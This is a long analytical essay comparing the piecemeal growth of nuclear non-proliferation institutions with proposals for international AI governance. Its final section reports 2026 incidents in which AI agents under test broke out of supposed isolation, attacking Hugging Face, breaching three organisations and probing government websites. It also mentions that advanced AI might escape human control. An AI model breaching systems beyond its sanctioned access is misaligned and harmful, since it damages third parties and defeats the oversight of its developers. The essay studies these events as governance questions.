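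A similar package failed in 2004. After President Bush asked the NSG to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to new countries, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed export controls that would bind every NPT member by treaty. He also wanted to make the Additional Protocol universal, bar withdrawal from the NPT, start talks on fissile material and bring the test ban into force. Washington welcomed the proposal on the protocol but rejected the test ban. The NPT review conferences of 2005 and 2010 produced no new formal safeguards duties, and in 2011 the suppliers tightened their own guidelines again. In this case, blocking new treaty duties encouraged the kind of workaround that had caused the resentment.

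No comparable outside event triggered the 2017 ban treaty. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni sees the treaty as a sign that the sequence of new institutions had begun to sustain itself. This fits Egeland's view that slow disappointment produces new disarmament bodies more than alarm does.

### The exemption for India

The clearest example of the sequence began in July 2005, when Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to open civil nuclear trade between their countries. The NSG's 1992 condition blocked this trade because it required comprehensive safeguards, which India could not accept without giving up its weapons.

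An NPT amendment to change India's status had almost no chance of passing, because it would have needed the approval of a majority of all members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member then on the IAEA's Board. The NSG had only 45 members, and several hoped to sell India reactors. It decided by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until India repeated its voluntary promise not to test. On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the safeguards condition. India agreed to IAEA safeguards on the 14 of its 22 reactors that it classed as civilian.

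India now had a benefit that other countries had received for giving up the bomb. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, this led many of them to question what they gained from keeping to the NPT. She adds that observers link the exemption to Pakistan's refusal to let talks on a fissile material treaty begin.

Those talks belong to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any of the 65 members can block a decision. In May 2009 the conference adopted a programme of work that included the talks, and Pakistan did not object. Later that year Pakistan blocked the work from starting, and it has opposed the talks ever since. It argues that imported fuel for India's power stations frees Indian uranium for bombs, and that a ban on producing more fissile material would preserve India's larger stock.

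This last link is the weakest. Pakistan already had a smaller stock than India before the exemption, and it had resisted the talks in the 1990s. China had tied the talks to a treaty on weapons in space, which the United States opposed. Pakistan's consent in May 2009, eight months after the exemption, also makes a simple causal link less likely. The exemption probably hardened Pakistan's position and gave it a better public argument, but a treaty would have been doubtful even without the exemption.

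The link between the NSG and the NPT's loss of authority is better supported, though it needs qualifying. Under the older Zangger rules, India could have bought a reactor if inspectors could check the fuel. The NSG therefore waived a restriction it had added itself. But NPT members had endorsed that restriction at their 1995 conference, so many of them saw the waiver as a broken promise.

### How strong the evidence is

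Eilstrup-Sangiovanni uses process tracing, which means following a chain of events closely to see whether each one led to the next. In her account, a shock makes fragmentation more likely but never certain, and the likelihood grows as the sequence continues. That claim is reasonable, but a single history can hardly refute it. If governments had strengthened the IAEA after 2001, that would have been unlikely under the theory but still consistent with it.

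Her three periods also provide less evidence than three separate cases would, because each starts with the institutions that the last one left behind. She took them from earlier studies that had identified them as turning points, so quiet years and shocks without results get little attention. And she could not test whether officials' freedom matters, because it hardly changed throughout.

Two details are open to doubt. She writes that the NSG brought in France, West Germany and Japan, which the Zangger Committee had left out. But the American plan of March 1974 lists West Germany and Japan among the committee's participants, so only France was missing. She also says the suppliers resumed regular meetings in March 1991 in response to what inspectors found in Iraq, although the post-war inspections began two months later. Neither point overturns her argument, since France was the supplier that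 mattered most in 1974 and the exporters did bypass the IAEA in 1991.

Bad relations between the great powers are another explanation, since they would have made reform harder after 2000 no matter how many forums existed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni accepts that such outside causes matter, and claims only that the structure of the institutions matters too, and increasingly so.

Her comparisons with other fields help separate the effects of unplanned growth from those of the focal treaty's design. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives all its members the same basic duties and, in her judgement, includes every important state. It has kept its central place more easily than the NPT. The GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, allowed members to form regional trade areas under certain conditions, so later agreements had a recognised place in the system. The NPT's unequal terms and rigid membership may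 therefore have done as much harm as the unplanned additions around it.

### Order without a designer

One reason to expect a more orderly outcome is that the same governments usually belong to several overlapping bodies. Gehring and Faude (2014), in *A theory of emerging order within institutional complexes*, call this situation "nested games". A government may compete to have its preferred rules adopted in one body, but it also has an interest in keeping the wider set of institutions working. Competition can then push each body towards the tasks it does best. For example, the World Trade Organization, the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency came to handle different aspects of trade in genetically modified crops.

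In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, Pratt went through more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring and counted cases of deference, in which one organisation accepts another's exercise of authority. The UN Security Council, for instance, has accepted rules on terrorist financing from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

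Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to make rules on separate parts of a problem. They deferred partly for efficiency and partly because of power, since organisations with weaker members tended to defer to those with stronger ones. A division of labour can therefore emerge without anyone designing it and still favour powerful states. Deference between any two organisations was fairly rare. In an average year, about 6 per cent of one organisation's documents deferred to a particular other organisation.

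Elsig, Kim and colleagues argue that regime complexes become more hierarchical as the links between their institutions grow stronger. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks nuclear weapons may be an exception. Specialization requires officials who can adjust their own institution's work, and governments have been reluctant to give nuclear institutions that freedom.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about the nuclear record.

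| What to look for | If additions cause disorder | If bodies specialize | Nuclear record |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new rules treat older ones | They compete with them | They rely on them | Often reliance: NSG members require IAEA safeguards, and Resolution 1540 leaves the IAEA's responsibilities unchanged |
| Why governments chose another forum | Opponents had blocked reform in the old one | No existing body did the job | Blocked reform for enrichment exports; a missing task for searches of ships |
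| Reform of the focal institution after each shock | Harder each time | No steady decline | Large in the 1990s, small in the 2000s |
| Conflicts between rules | They last and spread | They shrink as bodies adjust | The dispute over access to technology has lasted since the 1970s |

How orderly these institutions are depends on the subject. Reactor safety has a fairly clear division of labour. The IAEA serves the safety treaties and advises governments, while the operators' association WANO inspects plants through its members. No rival safety organisation appeared after Chernobyl or Fukushima. Export controls and disarmament fit the reactive sequence better, because their rules separate countries that have the technology or the weapons from countries that don't, and a new forum usually favours one side. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied mainly non-proliferation and disarmament, where disorder was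 most likely. A count like Pratt's, applied to nuclear documents since 1970, would show whether newer bodies have become less willing to defer to the IAEA and the NPT.

### Rules that come too early or too late

An orderly set of institutions may still have poor rules. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that early international rules on a technology tend to be weak, and that later ones tend to change little. He builds on the "dilemma of control", which David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can still control it but don't know enough about its harms. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

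Rabitz argues that early cooperation is difficult because governments are uncertain about a new technology's risks and benefits, and because a few countries own most of it. These countries expect to benefit and resist restrictions, while the others worry more about the risks. Both problems ease as knowledge and equipment spread. Meanwhile, companies, regulators, universities and existing guidelines adapt to the technology, which makes changing course harder. Rabitz calls this sociotechnical lock-in. Later rules may be legally binding, but they mostly repeat the earlier guidelines.

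Rabitz's example of the early stage is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. Governments have produced non-binding guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes and non-binding decisions under the biodiversity treaty. The review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed synthetic biology without setting specific rules. Experts still disagree about how to define the field, and institutions in China and a few industrialised countries dominate the research. Poorer countries want a share of the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has resisted rules that might weaken its companies' patents or require heavy risk assessments. Rabitz sees similar problems in AI, where there is deep uncertainty and research is concentrated in a few places.

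Rabitz uses nuclear power as his example of the late stage. In 2024, 32 countries had working reactors, although half of the reactors were in China, France and the United States. Engineers and governments had learned a great deal about accidents, costs and waste. Early proposals for the waste had included launching it into the Sun. Cooperation should have become easier, and governments did adopt more binding treaties, but Rabitz finds that these mostly turned existing guidelines into law, even after Chernobyl.

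The 1986 conventions fit this pattern closely, since their negotiators worked from voluntary guidelines only one or two years old. The failure, after Fukushima, of the Swiss amendment that might have forced owners to rebuild old reactors also fits. Inspections fit less well. The Additional Protocol gave inspectors substantially new powers forty years after the IAEA opened, because Iraq had discredited the old method.

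Rabitz also claims that governments would have built better safety institutions without lock-in, which is harder to establish. Governments have objected to outside control of their nuclear plants since the 1940s, before there was a nuclear power industry to protect, so concern for sovereignty could explain much of the institutions' weakness. Because he uses a different technology for each stage of his theory, neither example tests the whole theory.

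### The gaps that remain

A system that grows by additions tends to keep the gaps that are expensive to close, even when a shock has focused attention on them for years. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn and help each other in nuclear accidents, but they took another eight years to adopt a treaty on preventing accidents, and that treaty was vague about closing unsafe reactors. Rabitz notes that problems with transparency and notification persisted from Chernobyl to Fukushima and beyond.

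Other gaps come from the limits of the older agreements. States outside the NPT are not bound by its main duties, and governments that want to deal with them have to make exceptions in other rules. New rules can also leave out whatever a powerful government objects to, as happened with the guarding of military nuclear material. These gaps are hard to close with another agreement, because the states concerned can block it or refuse to join.

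Some subjects have a forum but make no progress there. The proposed fissile material treaty has been on the agenda in Geneva for three decades, but the concessions that might satisfy Pakistan or China concern other subjects, including nuclear trade and weapons in space, some of which are handled in other forums. Adding institutions doesn't help much when the necessary deal has to cover subjects that belong to different ones.

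Pratt (2015), in *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes*, identifies two problems with overlapping institutions. Governments or companies can exploit inconsistent rules, and several bodies may do the same work. China, for example, joined the NSG in 2004 but kept supplying reactors to Pakistan, claiming that an earlier agreement covered them.

Gaps also open when technology changes but the rules don't, as the suppliers found with dual-use goods after their long break from full meetings. Earth System Governance's *Institutional drift in international biotechnology regulation* describes the same problem in biotechnology, where new techniques keep creating gaps that international bodies have failed to close. It attributes much of this to insufficient knowledge and recommends larger, more centralised scientific assessments. Regular assessments could reveal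 gaps before an accident or a secret programme does, although governments would still have to agree to close them.

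## Does the nuclear record show that planned AI institutions are unrealistic?

Nuclear history counts against one kind of AI proposal, a treaty in which governments accept burdensome limits on AI before anything has gone badly wrong. Many proposals are more modest. Some list the tasks an international body might perform and leave open how it would start. Under others, AI institutions would grow in stages, much as the nuclear ones did. To use nuclear history against all of these proposals, a sceptic would have to show that governments will refuse even modest planned steps until there is a disaster.

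### How the proposals expect institutions to begin

The most ambitious proposals rely on a founding agreement that settles the main duties at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical ways to monitor AI chips, describes two of them. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty whose members could check on one another. Ramiah and colleagues want a "Global Compute Pause Button", with caps on computing power, licences for chips and chip registers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites others, including proposals for a treaty capping computing power worldwide (2023) and for an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (2025).

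Other proposals read more like menus. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four models:

- A commission of experts would assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- A governance organisation would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance.
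- A partnership of governments and companies would widen access to advanced AI, especially in poorer countries.
- A joint research project would work on making AI safer.

They leave open whether these should be new organisations or existing ones with new tasks. Duncan Snidal, who helped write *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, is one of the eleven authors, and they use a similar method, starting from a problem and asking what kind of institution would fit it. Maas and Villalobos (2023) catalogue seven such models from the wider literature. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, cite that catalogue for aims such as building consensus, enforcing rules, responding to emergencies and sharing benefits. They then compare five security agreements by purpose, powers, governance and breaches. They don't compare how the agreements came about, so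 their lessons are more about what an inspectorate needs than how to get governments to create one.

A third group expects AI governance to grow piecemeal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites two earlier works for the view that AI may end up with a regime complex of overlapping bodies. These are Cihon, Maas and Kemp's *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) and a 2024 paper by Klein and Patrick, who also reject copying any single existing organisation.

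Belfield's plan has four connected parts: national regulation, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and an American-led partnership with allies and companies to build the most advanced AI. He expects each part to develop in phases. The agency would grow out of joint work by national AI safety institutes, which would first test models, then share methods, agree on standards at regular summits, and later try out inspections. He thinks this may take years or decades. None of the phases depends on a disaster, because he expects the first structures to create pressure to close loopholes and stop countries from undercutting each other.

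Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also wants a body with functions like the IAEA's but would begin with three minimal rules for new AI chips. One of these rules would require a signed record of every large training run. Governments could add more rules as trust grew.

The World Internet Conference's framework is harder to classify. It calls for widely accepted rules "at the earliest opportunity", but it borrows separate functions, including accident notification from the 1986 nuclear conventions, and describes building the system gradually.

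| Kind of proposal | Examples | How the institutions would begin | What a crisis-by-crisis history suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Treaties capping computing power | Governments accept the main duties together | Adoption is unlikely before a serious alarm |
| Menu of functions | Ho and colleagues; Maas and Villalobos | Left open | Little, since these make no prediction |
| Piecemeal growth | Belfield; Gomes; Klein and Patrick | Existing bodies and rules expand in stages | The form is plausible, but the steps may need shocks |

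### What the research on the nuclear analogy says about timing

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* is a review by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI, and found 43. They cover international security, international institutions, domestic safety regulation, and the early years of a new technology.

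Critics of the analogy usually point out how different AI and nuclear technology are. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy don't depend on similarity. Nuclear strategy provides concepts for thinking about dangerous rivalries, and nuclear failures are examples of mistakes to avoid. The radical plans of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally radical plans for AI.

Hatz's review contains little about crises. Its main finding on timing comes from Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the years from 1944 to 1951. They found that the atomic bomb and the sense of international crisis briefly made governments consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive, such as giving an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz concludes that a new technology can open a short window for ambitious proposals, even if most of them fail. She does not discuss India's test, Chernobyl,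 the discovery in Iraq or the 2001 attacks. The research she summarises therefore gives little direct support to the claim that AI institutions must arrive crisis by crisis.

In another of the 43 works, Boudreaux and colleagues explain the NPT without appealing to a sudden event. They argue that the treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

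Two features of this literature may distort its lessons. Governments in the late 1940s did not agree on a response to Hiroshima, yet several authors contrast today's disagreement about AI risks with what Hatz calls "the unified response" to the bombing. The review also excluded works that argue for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI. That was a reasonable way to limit the search, but governments did extend an existing institution after the discovery in Iraq.

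### The argument against planning

The case against planned AI institutions combines a claim about nuclear history with an explanation of it:

1. Nuclear institutions came from shocks.
2. They did so because governments give up authority only when doing nothing would cost them more.
3. The same is true of AI.
4. Governments will therefore not adopt a planned set of AI institutions, and specialised bodies will appear one crisis at a time.

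Chesterman comes close to this view. He holds that major institutional change requires crisis, and he reports that when UN members discussed AI at a summit in 2024, there was no appetite or money for an ambitious new structure. He describes AI as a fast-moving challenge on which governments have no consensus and little will to coordinate.

### Did nuclear institutions come from shocks?

Only some nuclear institutions grew out of a crisis, as the cases in "Bodies without a shock, and shocks without a body" show. The IAEA and the NPT are among the exceptions. This is a problem for the argument that planned AI institutions are unrealistic, because later nuclear reforms built on those two, and AI has no equivalent of either. If AI needs a foundation first, their founding is the more relevant precedent, and in both cases years of diplomacy mattered more than any single crisis.

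A sceptic could drop the claim that shocks drove the creation of nuclear institutions and still have a good argument. Governments designed several nuclear bodies with care, but nobody planned them as a set. By this argument, AI institutions will also come one at a time, whatever prompts each of them. The American proposal of 1946 was the closest governments came to a comprehensive nuclear plan, and it failed even though the bomb had destroyed two cities the year before. That example counts against both sides, because a huge shock and a detailed plan together were not enough. It is also a single case, a limitation that Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge in their study of the period.

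The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, is a counterexample. Its negotiators planned the rules together with an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Wasil and colleagues note that the negotiators modelled the organisation on the IAEA, and that it now has 193 member states. The negotiators could learn from more than three decades of nuclear inspections, and planners of AI institutions can learn from both the nuclear and chemical examples. But the convention created one body for one kind of weapon, whose use governments had already banned in 1925, so it doesn't show that negotiators can plan a whole set of institutions.

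### Do governments wait until doing nothing costs more?

This broad claim is hard to deny, because a government that signs a treaty has presumably decided that staying out would be worse. But it supports the argument only if disasters are the main thing that changes such decisions. In the nuclear cases, other motives often had the same effect. Exporters joined the Zangger talks partly to keep competition fair, and Brazil and Argentina accepted mutual inspection partly to increase trade with each other.

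AI proposals are designed to create similar motives. Gomes argues that the alternative to common rules is many conflicting ones. In 2025, legislators in 42 American states introduced bills on AI. He thinks chip makers would rather meet one international standard than many national ones, just as nearly 200 countries came to accept common standards for aviation.

Belfield relies on access to advanced chips as the reward for meeting the agency's standards. Stockpiling chips wouldn't help for long, because each generation is soon out of date. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might refuse AI products from places without certified regulation, as they already refuse flights from places that don't meet aviation standards.

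These incentives depend on government policy, which can change. In January 2025 the United States adopted a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that gave approved buyers easier access, then withdrew it in May. Such incentives also work better for modest duties than for severe ones. A company may welcome a common safety test because it saves money, but a cap on its largest training runs would threaten its business. Governments likewise accepted modest nuclear duties much more readily than severe ones.

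Intrusive inspection is probably the hardest case. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to allow only as much transparency as the risk seems to justify, which partly supports the sceptic's view. But governments can learn about a risk without suffering a disaster. Belfield hopes that independent tests of new models will provide evidence of the risk, for example by measuring how much a model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

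Chesterman writes that by mid-2026 the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had raised cybersecurity concerns that showed signs of changing governments' calculations. The Trump administration, which had shown little interest in regulating AI, arranged for officials to examine advanced models before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the tests were secret. The episode suggests that an alarming demonstration of what a model can do may be enough to produce a small national measure, which is still far short of an international inspectorate.

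### Speed

Even if AI institutions follow crises, nuclear timetables would be far too slow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the cost would fall to one ten-thousandth over the eight years between Chernobyl and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and by more than a third in the five months that the 1986 conventions took. By the time a slow treaty restricted a dangerous type of model, many more people could afford to build one.

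This makes waiting for crises a worse policy but doesn't make it less likely. It also makes planning harder. Ho and colleagues point out that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so a treaty with fixed technical limits could be obsolete before it entered into force. Planners can partly avoid this by agreeing on a procedure for changing the limits instead of setting them permanently, but governments would then have to trust whoever runs the procedure.

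Fast AI progress might also bring crises closer together. The four famous nuclear shocks came twelve, five and ten years apart, so governments had time to finish most of their response to one before the next. If AI crises came months apart, governments would still be negotiating over one when another occurred. They might combine their responses in a single agreement, or spread them across separate measures as they did after 2001.

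A crisis could also come before the technology needed to respond to it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, including chips that record how much computing they do and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. After an early crisis, governments might agree to cap computing power without a reliable way to check compliance. The negotiators of 1986 had an easier task, because their conventions mostly required governments to pass on information they already had.

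### Whether anyone would recognise the crisis

The argument depends on an AI crisis being as hard to hide as Chernobyl, but such a crisis could stay as hidden as the Kyshtym explosion. Harm from AI might leave nothing comparable to radioactive fallout. A cyberattack by an AI system could look like the work of human hackers, and an engineered disease might never be linked to the model that helped design it. Chesterman calls for rules to ensure that people can trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state, which is not guaranteed at present.

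Governments might also agree on the facts but disagree about the cause. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, some officials will blame the criminal, and others will blame the developer, the hospital's poor security or the lack of international rules. Reformers would then lack a specific failure to fix, like the one that the discovery in Iraq revealed.

There may be a long series of small events instead of one big one. The World Internet Conference, using figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of this increase probably reflects wider use of AI and closer press attention. A slow accumulation of incidents could eventually push governments to act, or it could make people used to the harm. Chesterman fears something like the second outcome. He compares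 AI with climate change, a slow crisis that governments find hard to act on even though the science is fairly clear.

On the other hand, the largest AI projects are easy to see. Belfield points to their huge data centres, heavy use of electricity and dependence on scarce chips. These signs would help inspectors find a secret project, but would not help them learn what a finished model had done once criminals had a copy of it.

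### Whether there would be a second chance

Building institutions crisis by crisis works only if governments can still learn from each crisis afterwards. They could after all four nuclear shocks, although two of them were terrible. Some researchers think that an advanced AI system could permanently escape human control or even cause human extinction. If the first serious AI crisis had either result, governments could not build institutions in response. Ho and colleagues note that experts disagree sharply about these risks, but still conclude that some problems may require international action before the harm occurs.

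That possibility won't persuade a government that doubts the danger, so it doesn't make planned institutions more likely. But it does make the prediction that institutions will grow crisis by crisis less reassuring, because they can grow that way only if the early crises are survivable.

A sceptic can answer that smaller failures will probably come first. Nuclear weapons also carried a risk of irreversible catastrophe, yet governments responded to a near miss by setting up the Moscow–Washington hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. But the leaders of both countries had lived through that crisis and knew how close catastrophe had come. With AI, a developer might be the only one to know about a near miss, and would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

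### Private control

The governments that negotiated the early nuclear agreements owned or closely controlled most of the technology. According to Chesterman, private companies now make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, including what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. He finds it telling that in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, governments commit to making their digital technology laws comply with international human rights law but only call on companies to respect human rights.

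Private control could delay an official response to a crisis. Officials might need the company's records to find out what happened, and then a new national law to carry out a treaty. Gomes considers the cooperation of chip makers a bigger obstacle to his plan than the technology.

But companies can also act sooner than governments, as nuclear operators did on reactor safety after Chernobyl. An industry body for AI would need few members. In 2024 Belfield estimated that rules for the most advanced AI could concentrate on five to ten companies. He adds that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three producers, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59. AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' fear that one accident could discredit them all, but unlike nuclear operators, they also compete to release better products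 first.

### A forecast does not refute a recommendation

Even if every premise were true, the argument would only predict what governments will do, whereas Ho and colleagues mostly ask what governments would need to do. People can recommend a vaccination programme while expecting the health ministry to delay it until an epidemic, and the delay would not prove them wrong about the vaccine. Governments may also adopt a plan after a crisis that they reject today, as "Preparing institutions before a crisis" discusses.

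Still, a recommendation isn't much use if nobody who could act on it has a reason to. Chesterman makes this criticism of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), counting more than 400 uses of the word "we". He writes that explaining why "we" need global rules is different from explaining why the governments and companies with real power would create them. Maas criticises the "epistemic and political pessimism" that treats the future of AI as too uncertain or too inevitable for present choices to matter. Both points are fair, because a forecast of failure can discourage the efforts that might have prevented it, and a proposal is more convincing if it identifies who would have to agree and what they would gain.

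Plans that connect several institutions have a further weakness, because governments may adopt only some of the institutions. In Belfield's plan, countries cut off from chips could regain access only through the agency. A frightened government could tighten export controls within weeks, while the agency might take years to negotiate. Belfield expects the agency to begin among American allies, without China, and Ho and colleagues warn that such clubs can make it harder to bring in other countries later. If governments responded to a crisis by imposing the restrictions without creating the agency, the excluded countries would have much the same complaint as those that nuclear suppliers refused in the 1970s, and less reason to join when the agency opened.

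## Are AI institutions appearing one crisis at a time?

Governments built their first AI institutions without waiting for an AI disaster. Between 2023 and 2025 they set up testing institutes and two UN bodies, held a series of summits, and adopted a European law. In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into real computer systems. The responses so far have been mostly voluntary or national.

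### Bodies that came before any disaster

The nearest thing to a shock in the first period was OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch showed how fast the technology was improving and made officials worry about the next models, although nobody had died and no important system had failed.

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The same week, the British and American governments announced safety institutes, which are public offices that test new models for dangerous abilities, usually with the developer's cooperation. According to the World Internet Conference, the United States promoted an international network of such institutes, which works on joint testing. The network first met in San Francisco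 in November 2024.

The UN took longer. The Secretary-General appointed an advisory body of 39 experts, which published two reports. The General Assembly passed a resolution proposed by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI, and another proposed by China on helping poorer countries build up their own AI. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a global dialogue in which governments discuss policy.

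The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these measures that legally binds developers. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks, must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

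| Institution | Earlier proposal | What changed after ChatGPT | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes and summits | Calls in 2021 for governments to monitor AI themselves | Governments provided money and staff | National offices; an informal network; non-binding declarations |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Drafts of 2021–22 | Firm duties on the models themselves | Binding law in 27 countries |
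| UN scientific panel | French and Canadian plan of 2018 | UN members agreed to create it | Multilateral, advisory |
| UN global dialogue | The advisory body's report of 2024 | UN members agreed to create it | Multilateral, without power to decide |

The scientific panel has the longest history of these institutions. France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI in December 2018, partly modeled on the UN's climate panel, but by 2020 the plan had turned into a looser partnership. That June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he intended to set up an advisory body on AI, but he did not appoint its members until October 2023. The idea therefore predates ChatGPT, though ChatGPT's release helps explain the timing of the appointments.

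In Europe, ChatGPT strengthened rules that were already being negotiated, and the changes to the draft law are stronger evidence of this than timing. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and hardly dealt with models that could serve any purpose. Member governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT appeared. On 6 December 2022, six days after its launch, they adopted a text they had been negotiating for months. It extended some duties to general-purpose AI but left the details to a later decision. The final agreement, a year later, put duties directly on the developers of these models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

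The alarm did more to bring about the safety institutes. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had urged governments in 2021 to do their own measuring and monitoring of AI systems, but no government had planned an office like the British one before ChatGPT. The institutes have also changed with politics. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and both governments declined to sign the declaration at that year's Paris summit.

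### Design or alarm

Resolution 79/325 is a small example of deliberate design: in one decision, governments created two bodies and gave each its own job. They had done something similar with the two Chernobyl conventions, but this time they acted without a disaster to prompt them. But assessing evidence and holding discussions are among the least demanding tasks in the proposals for AI institutions, and neither body can inspect a laboratory or give orders to a government. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN can override its members' political will on technology. They describe most AI governance so far as transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

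Counting ChatGPT as a crisis would weaken the claim that institutions wait for crises. If a successful product is a crisis, nearly every year since 2022 has contained one, and the claim can explain any founding date, just as it could with the fourteen nuclear alarms. The claim would also no longer imply that governments need a disaster before they act, because an impressive demonstration would be enough.

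ChatGPT looks more like a tipping point. Several companies were building similar models, so another model would probably have caused the same alarm within a year or two. The EU would have passed its law without ChatGPT, perhaps with weaker rules on general-purpose models. The UN might have taken several more years to create its panel, since the idea was already nearly four years old when ChatGPT appeared.

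### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents and believed they were isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

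On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed American government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that they had also hacked an Australian government data portal.

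These events meet most of the definition of a shock. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden, became widely known, and exposed a gap in the rules. Developers were relying on their own precautions to keep tests away from other people's systems, and no worldwide agreement required them or their governments to warn anyone when those precautions failed.

It is less clear whether the incidents amount to a crisis. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues described three forms an AI crisis might take, and the July attack fits one of them fairly well: a failure that showed "a clear gap between assumed and actual human control". But two months after the attack, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, still placed the first crisis in the future. The incidents were break-ins with no reported deaths, and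 most people's lives went on as before.

The public also depended heavily on the companies for information. Hugging Face could report the July attack because it was the victim, but the public didn't learn of Anthropic's earliest case for about three months. Chernobyl stayed secret for less than three days because foreign instruments detected the fallout.

### What came before the attack and what came after

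Several measures from the summer and autumn of 2026 came around the time of the incidents but, judging by their dates, were not responses to them. The governor of Illinois signed a law on AI audits on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The EU's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, three weeks after the attack, but under a timetable that legislators had set in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, the American trade regulator, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, but according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

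Four other measures came late enough to be responses to the incidents. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to having independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. The incidents made such promises more urgent, but Amodei also had another reason. He wrote that AI systems were beginning to improve their own successors, which would have worried him even without any break-ins.

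The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September. Four days later President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

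| Measure | Date in 2026 | Type | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | 6 July | National (one American state) | None with the July attack, which came later |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | National | Doubtful; reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure |
| Embedded outside evaluators | 12 September | Voluntary | Likely, along with worry about the pace of AI |
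| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 25 September | Bilateral | Likely for the channel; weaker for the dialogue |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary | Likely |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | National | Plausible |
| Understanding on military AI | 19 November | Bilateral | Weak |

None of these measures is multilateral, and none created a specialised international body. China proposed such a body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. That was a year before the attack, so the incidents can't have prompted the proposal.

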